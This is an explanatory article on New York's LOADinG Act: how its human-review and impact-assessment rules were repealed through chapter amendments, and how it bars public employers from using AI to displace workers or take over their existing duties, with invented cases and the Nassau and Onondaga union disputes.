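# New York's LOADinG Act on automated decision-making in government

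## What the LOADinG Act is and how it was rewritten

The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, is a New York State law on how public bodies use artificial intelligence and other decision-making software. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 21, 2024. The legislature has since rewritten it three times, most recently in an act that Hochul signed on February 13, 2026, and little of the original text survives.

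As of December 2026, state agencies must post on their websites, by December 30 each year, a list of the software they use to make employment decisions, such as whom to hire, promote or dismiss. Under the 2026 act, local governments, school districts and public universities must do the same, but only "to the extent feasible" (New York State Senate, 2026). Their first lists are due on December 30, 2026. The Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), the state's central technology agency, must keep a public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use. Public employers across the state may not use an AI system to displace employees or to take over duties that employees currently perform. The law no longer requires a person to review automated decisions or an agency to test a system for bias before using it.

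Many published descriptions differ from this because the 2024 text did contain those safeguards. ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI* reported that agencies would have to assess their software and publish the results, and that AI could not decide unemployment or child care benefits without human monitoring. That matched the bill Hochul had just signed, but within two months the legislature voted to repeal both rules. A month after that vote, the introduction to City & State's *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda* (2025) still described a law that "prohibits its use in some cases", which fits the repealed text better than its replacement. The legislature also repealed the act's short title, and the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez speaks* (2025) refers to a bill "previously known as the LOADinG Act", though unions and analysts have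 continued to use the name.

### Who wrote it and why

Kristen Gonzalez, a Democratic state senator from Queens, introduced the bill on June 5, 2023 as S7543. Assemblymember Steven Otis, also a Democrat, sponsored the matching Assembly bill, A9430. That bill had one Republican cosponsor, according to LegiScan's *NY A09430*.

The sponsors wanted rules for accountability, transparency and human oversight when state agencies hand decisions to software, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history of the law by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes its labor provisions. Gonzalez and Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, made a broader case in their article *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*. They cited algorithmic bias, deepfakes and the possible automation of millions of jobs, and argued for guardrails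 on the state's own AI tools in particular. Gonzalez also told the New York Times that the aim was to give the state "clear processes and standards" for bringing in new systems, according to Silicon UK's *New York Agencies Must Publish AI Assessments Under New Law*.

The bill contained no employment provisions for its first year, as the Manhattan Institute points out. The worker protections appeared only in the final print, S7543-B, which Gonzalez offered on the Senate floor on June 3, 2024. Both houses passed that version three days later, the Senate by 61 to 0 and the Assembly by 113 to 34, according to LegiScan's *NY S07543*. The worker protections have lasted better than the rest of the original act.

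### How a chapter amendment works

*Legislators Limit Use of AI in Automatic Renewal of Driver's Licenses* (Koprowski, 2024), written for the state bar association, explains that New York's legislature has until December 31 to send the governor a bill it has passed, and that the bill becomes law ten days after delivery unless the governor vetoes it. A bill that passes in June can therefore wait half a year, and the governor can use that time to bargain over its content.

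New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after both houses have passed it. Before the governor signs the bill as passed, legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill in the new session that makes the negotiated changes. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The LOADinG Act went through this procedure twice. According to the Manhattan Institute, Governor Hochul uses chapter amendments for about one bill in seven, roughly double the previous governor's rate. The public record includes both enacted texts but little about the negotiations. If the original act has a delayed effective date, the amendment can replace it before it takes effect.

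### The four enactments

The legislature delivered the 2024 act to Hochul on December 19, and she signed it two days later as Chapter 674, with approval memo no. 97, according to Open States' *S 7543*. The act's main rules were to take effect a year after signing. A requirement that agencies report their existing systems to the legislature took effect immediately, but agencies had a year to comply.

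On December 26, Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) described a last-minute deal to rewrite the act. The worker protections would expire in July 2028, and agencies would not have to test systems for harm to civil liberties before using them. According to Open States' *S 822*, the bill that carried out the deal, S822/A433, passed the Senate on February 10, 2025 and the Assembly on February 12, and Hochul signed it on February 14 as Chapter 96.

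This first amendment replaced the human-review and impact-assessment rules with the annual web list of employment software and the ITS inventory. It also moved the worker protections into the Civil Service Law, the state's main statute on public employment, and brought the effective date forward to July 1, 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403* (2025) reproduces the resulting annotation on the old impact-assessment section: "Effective and Repealed July 1, 2025". According to the Manhattan Institute's summary of the sponsor memo, Gonzalez wanted to streamline the transparency rules and was concerned that parts of the 2024 act were unnecessarily burdensome.

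Gonzalez and Otis tried again that spring with S7599-C/A8295-D, the 2025 expansion. It restored impact assessments, this time for every government body in the state down to fire districts, and extended the worker protections to schools and public universities. Two unions helped draft it, New York State United Teachers (NYSUT) and the Professional Staff Congress, which represents faculty and staff at the City University of New York (CUNY). NYSUT (2025) argued that governments at all levels were using AI to determine eligibility for benefits and were considering it for tutoring and educational counseling, often without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected. The Public Employees Federation (2025), a union of 54,000 state professional and technical workers, wrote to Hochul in July asking her to sign it.

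According to LegiScan's *NY S07599*, the Senate passed the expansion 59 to 0 on June 12, 2025, the Assembly passed it 143 to 2 on June 16, and Hochul signed it on December 19 as Chapter 711, with approval memo no. 86. The restored safeguards formed a new Article 5 of the State Technology Law, due to take effect a year later. The rest of the act took effect immediately.

Article 5 was repealed eight weeks later, when Hochul signed a second amendment, S8831/A9487, as Chapter 86 on February 13, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831*. The bill had passed both houses on January 21, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08831*, with a Senate vote of 55 to 1 (New York State Senate, 2026). The sponsor memo called it "a negotiated change to the underlying chapter", which does not explain why the article was repealed. The floor votes do not explain it either, since senators approved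 the safeguards and their repeal by nearly the same margin.

The second amendment cut the safeguards but extended the worker protections to counties, cities, towns and villages. It also fixed a drafting error. The 2025 expansion had put a ban on transferring work to AI in the sections of the Education Law that govern school staff, but the wording covered only duties that "employees of the state" perform. The new text names school district employees. Most of the second amendment took effect as though it had been part of the expansion, which is why *Legislative Victory* (2026), a notice from the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), dates the protection of local government workers from December 19, 2025.

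The table follows each rule through the four bill texts.

| Rule | 2024 act (Ch. 674) | First amendment (Ch. 96 of 2025) | 2025 expansion (Ch. 711) | Second amendment (Ch. 86 of 2026), current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Required where state agencies' systems affect benefits, rights, safety or welfare | Repealed | Mentioned only within the impact-assessment rule | Repealed |
| Impact assessment | Required of state agencies before use and every two years | Repealed | Restored for all government agencies, state and local | Repealed |
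| Disclosure | One report from each state agency to the legislature | Replaced by an annual web list of state agencies' employment tools | Adds an annual web list of other decision-making tools and a one-time report, for all government agencies | Additions repealed; state list of employment tools kept; local bodies, schools and universities post one "to the extent feasible" |
| Inventory | None | ITS inventory of state agencies' AI systems | Adds a second ITS inventory, of decision-making tools | Second inventory repealed, first kept |
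| Worker protection | State employees, covering existing and future duties | State employees, existing duties only | Adds school districts, public universities and community colleges | Adds counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts |

The 2025 expansion named community colleges in a section that the second amendment later repealed and replaced with separate provisions for each type of institution. The Manhattan Institute has published a similar table, but it lists the inclusion of community colleges as a change made by the second amendment.

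### Three definitions of the technology

Each rewrite also changed which software the law covers. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023) was the first version and had the broadest definition. It defined an "automated decision-making system" as any software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making", and it expressly included programs that apply predefined rules. It excluded calculators, spellcheckers, autocorrect, spreadsheets and electronic communications, as well as tools for internal tasks such as ordering supplies or processing payments, so long as they did not materially affect anyone's rights, benefits, safety or welfare.

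That definition covered more than what most people would call AI. Former employees of the state tax department told Law360 that it could cover automated programs the department uses to spot potential tax problems (*NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations*). The 2025 expansion revived the definition under the name "automated decision-making tool" (New York State Senate, 2025). It dropped the passage on predefined rules and excluded employment software, which already had a separate rule in the law. Neither version of the definition is in force.

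The disclosure duty now covers the "automated employment decision-making tool". The marked-up text of the New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A00433* (2025) shows how the legislature edited the 2024 definition to produce this one. It struck the word "support", added "materially" before "automate", and limited the definition to decisions about employment, including pay, hiring, recruitment, discipline, promotion and termination. It kept the exclusions for basic software. Removing "support" could matter a good deal. If a program ranks job applicants and a manager then picks one, the program plainly supports a decision, but an agency could argue that it does not materially automate or replace one.

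The ITS inventory and the worker protections both depend on the definition of "artificial intelligence system" in section 103-e of the State Technology Law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* (2025). The term means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, and that may "directly impact the public". A system does so if it would control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" the outcome of activities that bear on the public's safety, welfare or rights, such as policing, housing, hiring, health care, eligibility for benefits and child welfare. The definition includes machine learning and generative AI but excludes basic calculations, basic automation and fixed rule-based programs in which a set trigger starts a set action. The 2024 definition would clearly have covered a program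 that flags a tax return whenever a deduction passes a fixed threshold, but this one probably does not.

### What expires on July 1, 2028

The first amendment set an end date of July 1, 2028 for a single provision, the worker protection in section 80 of the Civil Service Law. The second amendment applied the same date to everything that remains of the 2025 expansion, including the protections for school staff. It also ties its own new sections to the expansion by providing that they take effect "in the same manner". The state's online code treats those sections as temporary, and its page for the local disclosure duty, the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* (2026), carries the note "Repealed July 1, 2028". If the other new sections are read the same way, the new protections for university staff also end that day.

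The state agencies' web list and the ITS inventory have no end date. The first amendment set none when it created them, and the second left both in place. The online code has no expiry note on section 103-e or on the heading of the article that contains the web-list rule, the New York State Senate's *Automated Employment Decision-making In State Government* (2026). If the legislature does nothing before July 2028, state agencies will still have to disclose their software, but the worker protections and the local disclosure duty will lapse.

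The online code is less reliable on the repealed provisions. Sections 1 and 2 of the second amendment repeal Article 5 and the second inventory outright. In spring 2026, however, the New York State Senate's website still displayed both, as *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026) and *Automated decision-making tool inventory* (2026). Both pages gave a revision date of February 27, two weeks after Hochul signed the repeal, and carried the note "Repealed July 1, 2028". Commercial copies, including Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501* (2026), repeated the mistake. A reader who trusted these pages would conclude that impact assessments are mandatory until July 2028.

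The most likely explanation is a clerical error. The website's editors had entered the act's additions, since the same site already showed the local disclosure duty created by section 6 of the second amendment. But they seem to have applied the new expiry date to the whole 2025 expansion without first removing the parts that the act repealed. The enacted text, which is authoritative, repeals those parts and also deletes the clause that would have brought Article 5 into force on December 19, 2026.

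## The human-review and impact-assessment rules that were repealed

The 2024 act set conditions for each stage of an agency's use of decision-making software, from purchase to possible shutdown. The legislature repealed these conditions before they took effect, and later did the same to the version it passed in 2025.

Suppose the state Department of Labor, which pays unemployment benefits, wants to buy a program that gives each new claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and holds payment on any claim that scores above 80.

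### When an agency needed human review

Section 402 of the 2024 act, as the New York State Senate printed it, covered three kinds of government function: delivering a public assistance benefit, anything with a "material impact on the rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare" of an individual, and anything that affects a person's statutory or constitutional rights. An agency could not use an automated decision-making system for any of these, or authorize the purchase of one, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The ban on use also applied to any entity acting on an agency's behalf, so an agency could not have avoided it by hiring a contractor to run the software.

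The fraud-scoring program falls under all three headings. The act listed unemployment benefits among those it covered, a held payment can leave a household without income, and state law entitles eligible claimants to the money. Before buying the program, the department would therefore have had to arrange for trained reviewers who understood the program's risks and limits and had the authority to overturn its decisions.

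The act was less clear about how much reviewers had to review. It defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control" of the decision-making process. If a program holds 500 claims a week, an examiner could have to look at every one, or a supervisor could check a sample and step in when something looks wrong. The word "continued" in the act ruled out a single check at launch, but the act set no minimum number of cases, so a short-staffed agency would probably have checked only a sample.

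### How the exclusion of federal programs would have worked

Insurance Journal's *New York State Government to Monitor Its AI Use* (2024) gave decisions about unemployment benefits as an example of what would need human monitoring. The act's definition of a public assistance benefit names unemployment benefits but excludes any federal program, even one the state administers. Unemployment insurance is a joint system in which federal law sets minimum standards, state law sets the benefits, and state taxes on employers pay for them.

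Regular unemployment benefits presumably counted as a state program, since otherwise the legislature would have had no reason to list them. The exclusion would then have applied to temporary federal benefits that state offices pay out, such as Pandemic Unemployment Assistance in 2020 and 2021. In another emergency like the pandemic, the Department of Labor might have used the same software to score two sets of claims under different rules.

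SNAP, the federal food assistance program, is a harder case. Supporters of the bill cited it in NYS AFL-CIO's *LOADinG Act will ensure state uses AI responsibly* as an area where automated systems already play a role. Because it is a federal program that the state administers, it fits the exclusion exactly. A recipient could still have argued that losing food assistance affects a person's welfare and statutory rights, so the system fell under the other two headings. The agency could have replied that the legislature meant to leave out federal programs entirely. The recipient seems to have the better argument, because the exclusion appears only in the definition of a benefit and does not limit the other headings. But the wording left room for a lawsuit over one of the largest benefit programs in the state.

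### What an impact assessment had to contain

Before using a system that section 402 allowed, an agency had to complete an impact assessment or have someone else complete it. Section 403 listed what the assessment had to include.

| Item | What the 2024 act required | In the invented fraud-scoring example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A description of the system's objectives | Stopping fraudulent claims before the first payment |
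| (b) | An evaluation of its ability to achieve them | The share of known frauds that the program catches in a set of old claims |
| (c) | A summary of the algorithms, and the design and training data behind them | Past claims that investigators marked as fraudulent or honest |
| (d) | Tests for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination; for cybersecurity and privacy risks; for public health or safety risks; and for foreseeable misuse | Error rates by race, sex or disability; the danger of leaked Social Security numbers; the danger that staff treat a high score as proof |
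| (e) | How far the system needs sensitive personal data, how the agency uses and stores it, and what control people have over it | Wage records, bank details and login locations |
| (f) | The procedure, "if any", for notifying people and informing them of their rights | A line in the letter that announces a hold on payment, or a statement that claimants receive no notice |

At least one of the people responsible for human review had to sign the assessment. This would have given the public a named person to hold accountable, but the signer would also have been vouching for a system they helped to run. The act did not require an independent assessor. The agency had to repeat the assessment at least every two years and before any material change that might alter the system's results. If the department had retrained its program on newer claims after eight months, it would probably have needed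 a new assessment then.

The bias test would have been difficult to carry out in full. It covered thirteen characteristics, including religion, sexual orientation and lawful source of income, and an unemployment office has little reason to record some of these. To test for bias on those, the department would have had to collect more sensitive data or estimate it. The list omitted age, although older workers might well have wanted to know how a fraud program treated them.

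Item (f) was also weak, because it required the agency to describe its notification procedure only if it had one, and no other provision required it to have one. A claimant could therefore have lost weeks of income because of a score without learning that the score existed.

Quinlan's *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI* reported, citing a spokesperson for Gonzalez, that agencies already used automated systems to issue driver's licenses, award benefits, process low-income housing applications and review taxes. The human-review rule would have covered those systems from the day it took effect, but the assessment rule applied to agencies "seeking to utilize or apply" a system, which arguably left out older software until an agency changed it. The act's one-time report to the legislature was to cover whether agencies had assessed their existing systems, so the drafters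 evidently expected that some systems would have no assessment.

### Delivery, publication and redaction

Under section 404, the agency had to send each assessment to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers at least 30 days before it put the system into use.

None of the recipients had to approve it, and the enacted text contains no approval step. Quinlan described the bill as requiring agencies to gain approval before using a system. A summary quoted in Biometric Update's *New York governor signs legislation addressing AI consumer data protection* refers to "unauthorized use", which may be the source of that idea. The bill's supporters pointed out in the NYS AFL-CIO article that, despite its title, it did "not require legislative oversight" of the tools. A governor or legislative leader who disliked what they read would have had 30 days to put pressure on the agency by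 other means.

The agency also had to publish the assessment on its website. It could redact information if it determined that disclosure would substantially harm public health or safety, infringe on someone's privacy, or significantly impair its ability to protect its technology or operations. Protecting a vendor's trade secrets was not one of these grounds, so the agency might have had to publish a summary of a vendor's algorithm and training data.

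The law had a separate, looser exception for fraud software. If a system included technology for detecting fraud, identity theft or other illegal activity, the agency could redact information without first finding that disclosure would do harm. Publishing a list of warning signs would help people avoid them. But the exception did not say which parts of the assessment could be withheld, so the agency might have redacted the error rates too. It would only have had to publish a statement of how it decided to redact. The governor and the legislative leaders would still have received the full document, because the exceptions applied to the web version.

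### The duty to stop using a biased system

If an assessment found that a system "produces discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced, despite any other law. Yet item (d) of the assessment also covered "mitigations" for any differences in performance between groups, which implies that an agency could correct a difference and keep using the system.

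Suppose the department tests its program on old claims that investigators have already checked. Among 8,000 honest claimants born in the United States, the program wrongly flags 240, or 3 percent. Among 1,500 honest claimants born abroad, it wrongly flags 90, or 6 percent. Honest immigrants are therefore twice as likely to have their payments held. The department removes one input, whether several claimants share an address, and tests again. The program now wrongly flags 48 of the 1,500 honest claimants born abroad, or 3.2 percent.

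The first result looks like a biased outcome and the second like a small difference that remains after mitigation, but the act gave no threshold for telling them apart. Read strictly, it would have required a shutdown over almost any measurable gap, and few systems would show no gap across thirteen characteristics. Under a more workable reading, the agency should fix what it can before launch and must stop only if the final assessment still finds discrimination. This reading gives the mitigation clause a purpose, but it also leaves the decision to the agency, which could avoid a shutdown by calling the gap a "performance difference".

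The act did not specify what should happen to past decisions. The department would have had to stop relying on old scores, but section 403 did not require it to reopen claims it had already denied because of them.

### Who could have enforced the rules

The 2024 act set no penalty, named no enforcement body and gave individuals no express right to sue. Most state agencies answer to the governor, who could have ordered them to comply. Legislators could have raised violations at budget hearings, and the State Comptroller could have audited agencies and published the results.

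An affected person would have had to rely on general law. New York courts can annul an agency's decision if the agency broke a legal duty in reaching it, usually in an Article 78 proceeding. A claimant whose benefits the department denied without human review could have challenged the denial on that ground, although an unemployment case would first have gone through a hearing and the state's appeal board. The claimant would also have needed to know that software was involved. Because agencies had no duty to notify people, the published assessment might have been the only way to find out, and an agency that ignored the law would not have published one.

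### What the 2025 expansion restored

The legislature passed the 2025 expansion as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), which restored the impact assessment as section 503 of a new Article 5. It copied the 2024 list almost word for word, including the apparent misprint "computational modes" for "models". It also restored the rules on delivery, publication, redaction and shutdown, and extended them to local governments.

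The ban on using or buying a system without human review did not return. Section 503 required assessments for tools "permitted under" section 502 "with continued and operational meaningful human review", but section 502 only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. The matching phrase in the 2024 act referred to section 402, which did permit some systems and forbid others. The mismatch dates back at least to an earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate, in which section 502 was already a disclosure rule.

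This left two ways to read section 503. An agency could have argued that it covered only tools with human review, which would have exempted fully automated tools, the riskiest kind, from both review and assessment. Or a court could have inferred a duty of human review from the signature rule, because an agency with no reviewer would have had nobody to sign the assessment. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the court would have had to infer a ban that the legislature had written out in full a year earlier and then repealed.

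Many people believed that the legislation required human review. QNS, a Queens news site, reported that the 2025 bill required "meaningful human oversight". NYSUT, the state teachers' union, wrote in its supporting memo that the February 2025 amendment had made automated systems subject to human review. The amendment had repealed that rule, as the legal newsletter Byte Back reported the same week. If the drafters made the same mistake as the union, they may have seen no need to restore a ban they thought was still in force. This is a guess, but it would explain why they kept the definition of human review and left out the rule that used it.

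The expansion also dropped the three headings that had limited the 2024 rules to important functions. As a result, a village that used software to rank its roads for repair might have needed a full assessment, including tests for discrimination based on religion and sexual orientation.

### When the rules would have taken effect

The original human-review and impact-assessment rules would have taken effect on December 21, 2025, according to *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402* (2024). The first amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), repealed them as of July 1, 2025.

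Article 5 would have taken effect on December 19, 2026. The New York State Senate's online code, *Impact assessments* (2025), gave the date as December 12, which does not match the signing date and is probably an error. Agencies would have had to post their first lists of tools by December 30. The second amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), backdated the article's repeal to the day Hochul signed the expansion.

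### Why the legislature dropped them

The official explanations give little detail. The sponsor memo for the first repeal cited unnecessary burdens, and the memo for the second mentioned only a negotiated change.

The concern about burden has some basis, because agencies lacked the data to run the bias tests and the shutdown rule had no threshold. But the objection seems more likely to have come from the governor's side of the negotiations than from Gonzalez. She sponsored the first repeal, but less than ten weeks after Hochul signed it, she introduced a bill to impose the same assessment on far more public bodies.

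Outside criticism does not explain the outcome either. Empire Center's *Unions reprogram NYS to do less with more* attacked the 2024 act as a gift to public employee unions at the expense of efficient government, but the deal kept most of the worker protections and removed the safeguards for the public.

In July 2026, Gonzalez told New York Focus for its article *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* that Governor Hochul had watered down the transparency provisions lawmakers originally proposed. As an example, the article incorrectly says that the version Hochul signed in late 2024 lets the state redact details from its public AI inventory. That version had no inventory, and the power to withhold details from one came with the first amendment. The 2024 act's redaction rules applied to impact assessments and were already in the bill the legislature passed. The repeal of human review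 and impact assessments would have been a much stronger example.

Her tone was different just after the first repeal. In March 2025 she told City & State that she was "really proud" of the amended law and called it "a worker justice piece of legislation". She did not complain about the lost safeguards, though she said the bill had been "closer to the name" when she introduced it. She also sponsored both repeals, but this is weak evidence that she agreed with them, since the governor may veto a bill if its sponsor refuses to introduce a negotiated amendment.

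Hochul's spokesperson, Kassie White, told New York Focus that the governor wants agencies to be "transparent about the uses of AI systems that directly impact the public", which describes the disclosure duty that replaced the safeguards. A spokesperson for ITS, which now asks agencies for risk assessments under its own policy, defended the state's record on "safe, responsible, and transparent" AI. Neither explained why the negotiators removed the human-review and assessment rules instead of narrowing them.

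## The ban on using AI to replace public employees' work

The main worker protections are now in subdivision 10 of section 80 of the Civil Service Law. The rest of section 80 governs the order in which public employers lay people off. Parallel clauses in the Education Law cover schools and public universities. These rules apply only to an "AI system" as the State Technology Law defines it. Most of them, perhaps all, expire on July 1, 2028.

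### What section 80(10) forbids

The current text, as the New York State Senate printed it in the second amendment, has three paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), an employer's use of an AI system may not affect employees' rights under an existing union contract, or change which union represents them or how that union and the employer bargain.

One of the two bans in paragraph (b) prohibits any use of AI that results in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees, including partial displacement such as a cut in non-overtime hours, wages or benefits. A county breaks this rule if it cuts a clerk's week from 40 hours to 30 because software now does some of the clerk's work, even though the clerk still has a job. The ban does not seem to cover a loss of overtime hours. The words "result in" mean that a union must show that AI caused the loss. If a county lays off ten clerks in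 a budget crisis and buys software six months later to clear the backlog, it will say that the budget was the cause.

The other ban, the transfer clause, stops an employer from giving an AI system any of the "existing duties and functions" that its employees currently perform.

Paragraph (c) protects existing employees' terms and conditions of employment, civil service status and union membership status. Its drafters ran two sentences together, writing that the use of AI "shall not alter" these rights "shall be preserved and protected". The error dates from the 2024 act and no rewrite has corrected it, but the meaning is clear enough.

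Section 80(10) sets no penalty and names no body to enforce it. It also has no exception for changes that a union accepts.

### Why the transfer clause goes further than a ban on layoffs

Unlike a ban on layoffs, the transfer clause protects the work itself. As the Manhattan Institute points out, it applies even if nobody loses a job, hours or pay. So it rules out a common compromise in which an employer promises not to lay anyone off and automates the work gradually as people retire. If one of five clerks retires, the employer may not give that clerk's share of the work to an AI system, because the other four still perform the same duty. The employer might try leaving all five posts empty until nobody performs the duty, but a court could well refuse to allow the automation even then.

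The 2024 act also barred the "transfer of future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees", but the first amendment removed that clause, as the New York State Legislature's marked-up text shows. The Manhattan Institute calls the clause the outer limit of what organized labor sought, and found no obvious precedent for it in American public-sector labor law. It would have covered new programs and probably growth in old ones. Without it, an agency whose claims double can argue that the extra claims are new work, which it may give to software, though a union would reply that sorting claims is one duty however many arrive.

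Without the future-duties clause, employers also have a reason to automate new work from the first day, because the transfer clause protects a task once employees start doing it.

The word "currently" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the day the clause took effect, which would fix the list of protected duties as of that day, or to the day an employer introduces the AI system. The second reading makes more sense, since an employer can only transfer work from people who are doing it at the time. No court has decided the question.

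### How the ban spread to schools, universities and local governments

The 2025 expansion was meant to extend the ban beyond state employees. According to the New York State Senate's print of the bill, it added clauses to four sections of the Education Law on abolishing school positions and created a new section 115 for public universities and community colleges. Section 115 contained the same drafting error about state employees as the school clauses, which left it unclear whether the ban covered staff at CUNY and the community colleges. The table shows the ban as it stands after the second amendment.

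| Employer | Where the ban is now | Which act first covered it |
|---|---|---|
| State, its agencies and public authorities | Civil Service Law 80(10) | 2024 act, in the State Technology Law |
| School districts | Education Law 2510, 2585, 2588 and 3013; Civil Service Law 80(10) | 2025 expansion |
| Boards of cooperative educational services, which run shared programs for school districts | Education Law 1950 and 3013; Civil Service Law 80(10) | 2025 expansion |
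| State University of New York | Education Law 355-a | 2025 expansion |
| CUNY | Education Law 6206 | 2025 expansion |
| Community colleges | Education Law 6306 | 2025 expansion |
| Counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts | Civil Service Law 80(10) | Second amendment |

School employees now have two overlapping protections. In New York City, the transfer ban in the Education Law names only "teaching and supervisory staff", so a school secretary there would have to rely on section 80(10), which covers the employees of any school district.

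The newly covered employers together employ far more people than the state government. Municipal governments and school districts outside New York City had 452,298 full-time workers in 2022, according to the Manhattan Institute, and more than 60 percent of them worked for school districts.

The second amendment narrowed the ban in one respect by deleting the words "automated decision-making tools." The expansion had applied the ban to these tools as well as to AI systems, which would have covered much simpler software.

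### Four invented cases

The following cases are invented. Each is set in a county social services department, which the ban has covered since December 19, 2025.

Twelve clerks sort 900 benefit claims a week into urgent, routine and incomplete. The department gives the sorting to a machine-learning system and moves the clerks to the phones, with the same pay and hours. Nobody has lost a position, but an AI system now performs the clerks' existing duty. The system meets the definition because its choices affect how soon a family gets help. The transfer clause clearly forbids this. This would be less certain if a clerk confirmed each label the system proposed, because the department could argue that clerks were still sorting the claims with a better tool.

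Suppose a caseworker decides who receives a benefit, uses a language model to draft the letter, then edits and signs it. The text does not settle whether the tool legally counts as an AI system or whether the department has transferred a duty. On the first question, the Manhattan Institute notes that, on a narrow reading, a drafting assistant falls outside the definition because it decides nothing. That reading is more convincing when the caseworker has already made the decision than when the model also suggests the reasons for a denial. On the second question, the displacement rule expressly covers partial displacement, but the transfer rule does not mention partial transfers. An employer could infer that it may hand over one step of a task, but a union could answer that composing letters is a separate duty, especially if it appears in the caseworker's job description.

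The third case is a script that returns any application without a signature and sends the rest to an office chosen by postal code. The definition excludes fixed rule-based programs, so the ban does not apply, even if clerks used to do the routing and one of them loses a job to the script. The clerk might have a claim under the union contract or other labor law, but not under section 80(10). The 2024 act's broader definition would have covered the script.

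Finally, the county creates a rent-aid program and has an AI system screen applicants from the start. No employee has ever screened applicants for this program, so no "currently performed" duty is being transferred. The department can probably go ahead, although the dropped clause on future duties would have prevented it. However, if its staff already screen people for other kinds of aid, a union could argue that eligibility screening is an existing function and only the program is new. The text does not specify how broadly to define a duty.

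Newsday reported on a real example similar to this last case in Suffolk County, where a pilot AI agent answers calls to the Consumer Affairs Division. The county's deputy technology commissioner said the agent had halved the number of calls that went to voicemail or other automated responses and was resolving about 200 calls a week by itself. The county has taken no work from anyone if nobody was answering those calls before, but it may have transferred a duty to the agent if staff used to listen to the messages and call people back.

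### The Nassau and Onondaga disputes

In September 2025, CSEA filed a charge against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office with the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), which decides labor disputes in New York's public sector. The union said an automated system had taken over its members' case-input work. Newsday reported that staff usually did this work at night and had earned overtime pay from it. The union's local president, Kris Kalender, told the paper that the office had made the change without talking to the union, "even though the law requires it".

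The charge was based on the duty to bargain and on the union's contract, not on the LOADinG Act, which did not yet cover counties. Long Island Press (2025) reported that the contract has a clause against subcontracting members' work. Kalender said that the clause dated from around 2021 and did not mention AI, but that the county's agreement with the vendor described a bot doing the members' work. According to CSEA, more than 200 people attended a rally against the system.

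The Manhattan Institute argues that a union could bring a similar charge today under the statute as well as the contract. The ban now covers counties, so it would apply to the employer, but the union would still have to prove that the bot is an AI system. CSEA defined a bot as an autonomous program that can interact with systems or users, which could describe a machine-learning model or a simple script that copies police data into a form. The law excludes "basic automation", so the script would probably be legal. The lost overtime would not count as a cut in "non-overtime" hours, so the union would have to rely mainly on the transfer clause.

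The institute found no dispute under the LOADinG Act itself in court and PERB decisions, but warned that charges and grievances often stay out of public view for a year or more. In October 2026, CSEA sued on behalf of 911 dispatchers in Onondaga County to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (Moss, 2026, *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls at N.Y. County 911*). The union argues that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software (Police1, 2026, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls*). The transfer clause contains this prohibition, so the case could produce the first court interpretation of the clause. No ruling had become public by early December.

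The union has a good case if dispatchers were answering these calls when the software took over. The definition of an AI system also expressly covers software that influences "the functioning of emergency services". The county could reply that a question about a parking ticket has no effect on anyone's safety or rights, but that defense is weaker because software that answers such calls must also recognize callers who are in danger.

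County officials told Central Current that the 911 center had a significant staffing shortage and that they hoped AI would help prevent burnout. Section 80(10) has no exception for understaffed offices, though these concerns may be a good reason to use the software. Minutes of a June 2025 committee meeting (Onondaga County, 2025) list several uses for the software, including translation, for which the county was paying an outside service. Replacing that service would not break the ban, which protects only work that public employees do.

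### The argument over jobs and productivity

The Manhattan Institute mainly objects that the ban blocks the uses of AI that would save the most. Much government work consists of intake, sorting, drafting and checking, and software saves labor by taking over these tasks. The institute cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average, and an experiment in which AI cut professionals' time on writing tasks by about 40 percent. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London estimated that 84 percent of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions, about 143 million a year, are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work annually.

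In the two experiments and the British trial, however, employees kept their duties and used AI to help with them. That use is close to the hypothetical drafting assistant, which the ban may well allow. Only the Turing Institute's figure concerns work that software might take over, and it is an estimate of potential savings. The evidence gives good reason to think AI can save public employees' time, but does not show how much of that saving the ban prevents. The two experiments also used models several years older than today's, so the savings are probably larger now.

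The text of the law does not support the institute's further claim that the law prevents almost any productivity improvement through AI. Employers may still use AI for new work, for work that contractors do, and for internal tasks with no direct effect on the public. The objection is much stronger for public-facing work that employees already do.

The institute also predicts that managers will read the ban as broadly as possible and confine AI to marginal uses. The law does not define "displacement" or "duties and functions currently performed", and an agency that guesses wrong faces a charge or a lawsuit, while the benefits of a successful system are spread across the public. Julie Samuels, president of the technology industry group Tech:NYC, raised a similar concern in 2024, telling reporters that the law moved too far from "allowing government to experiment", according to Silicon UK.

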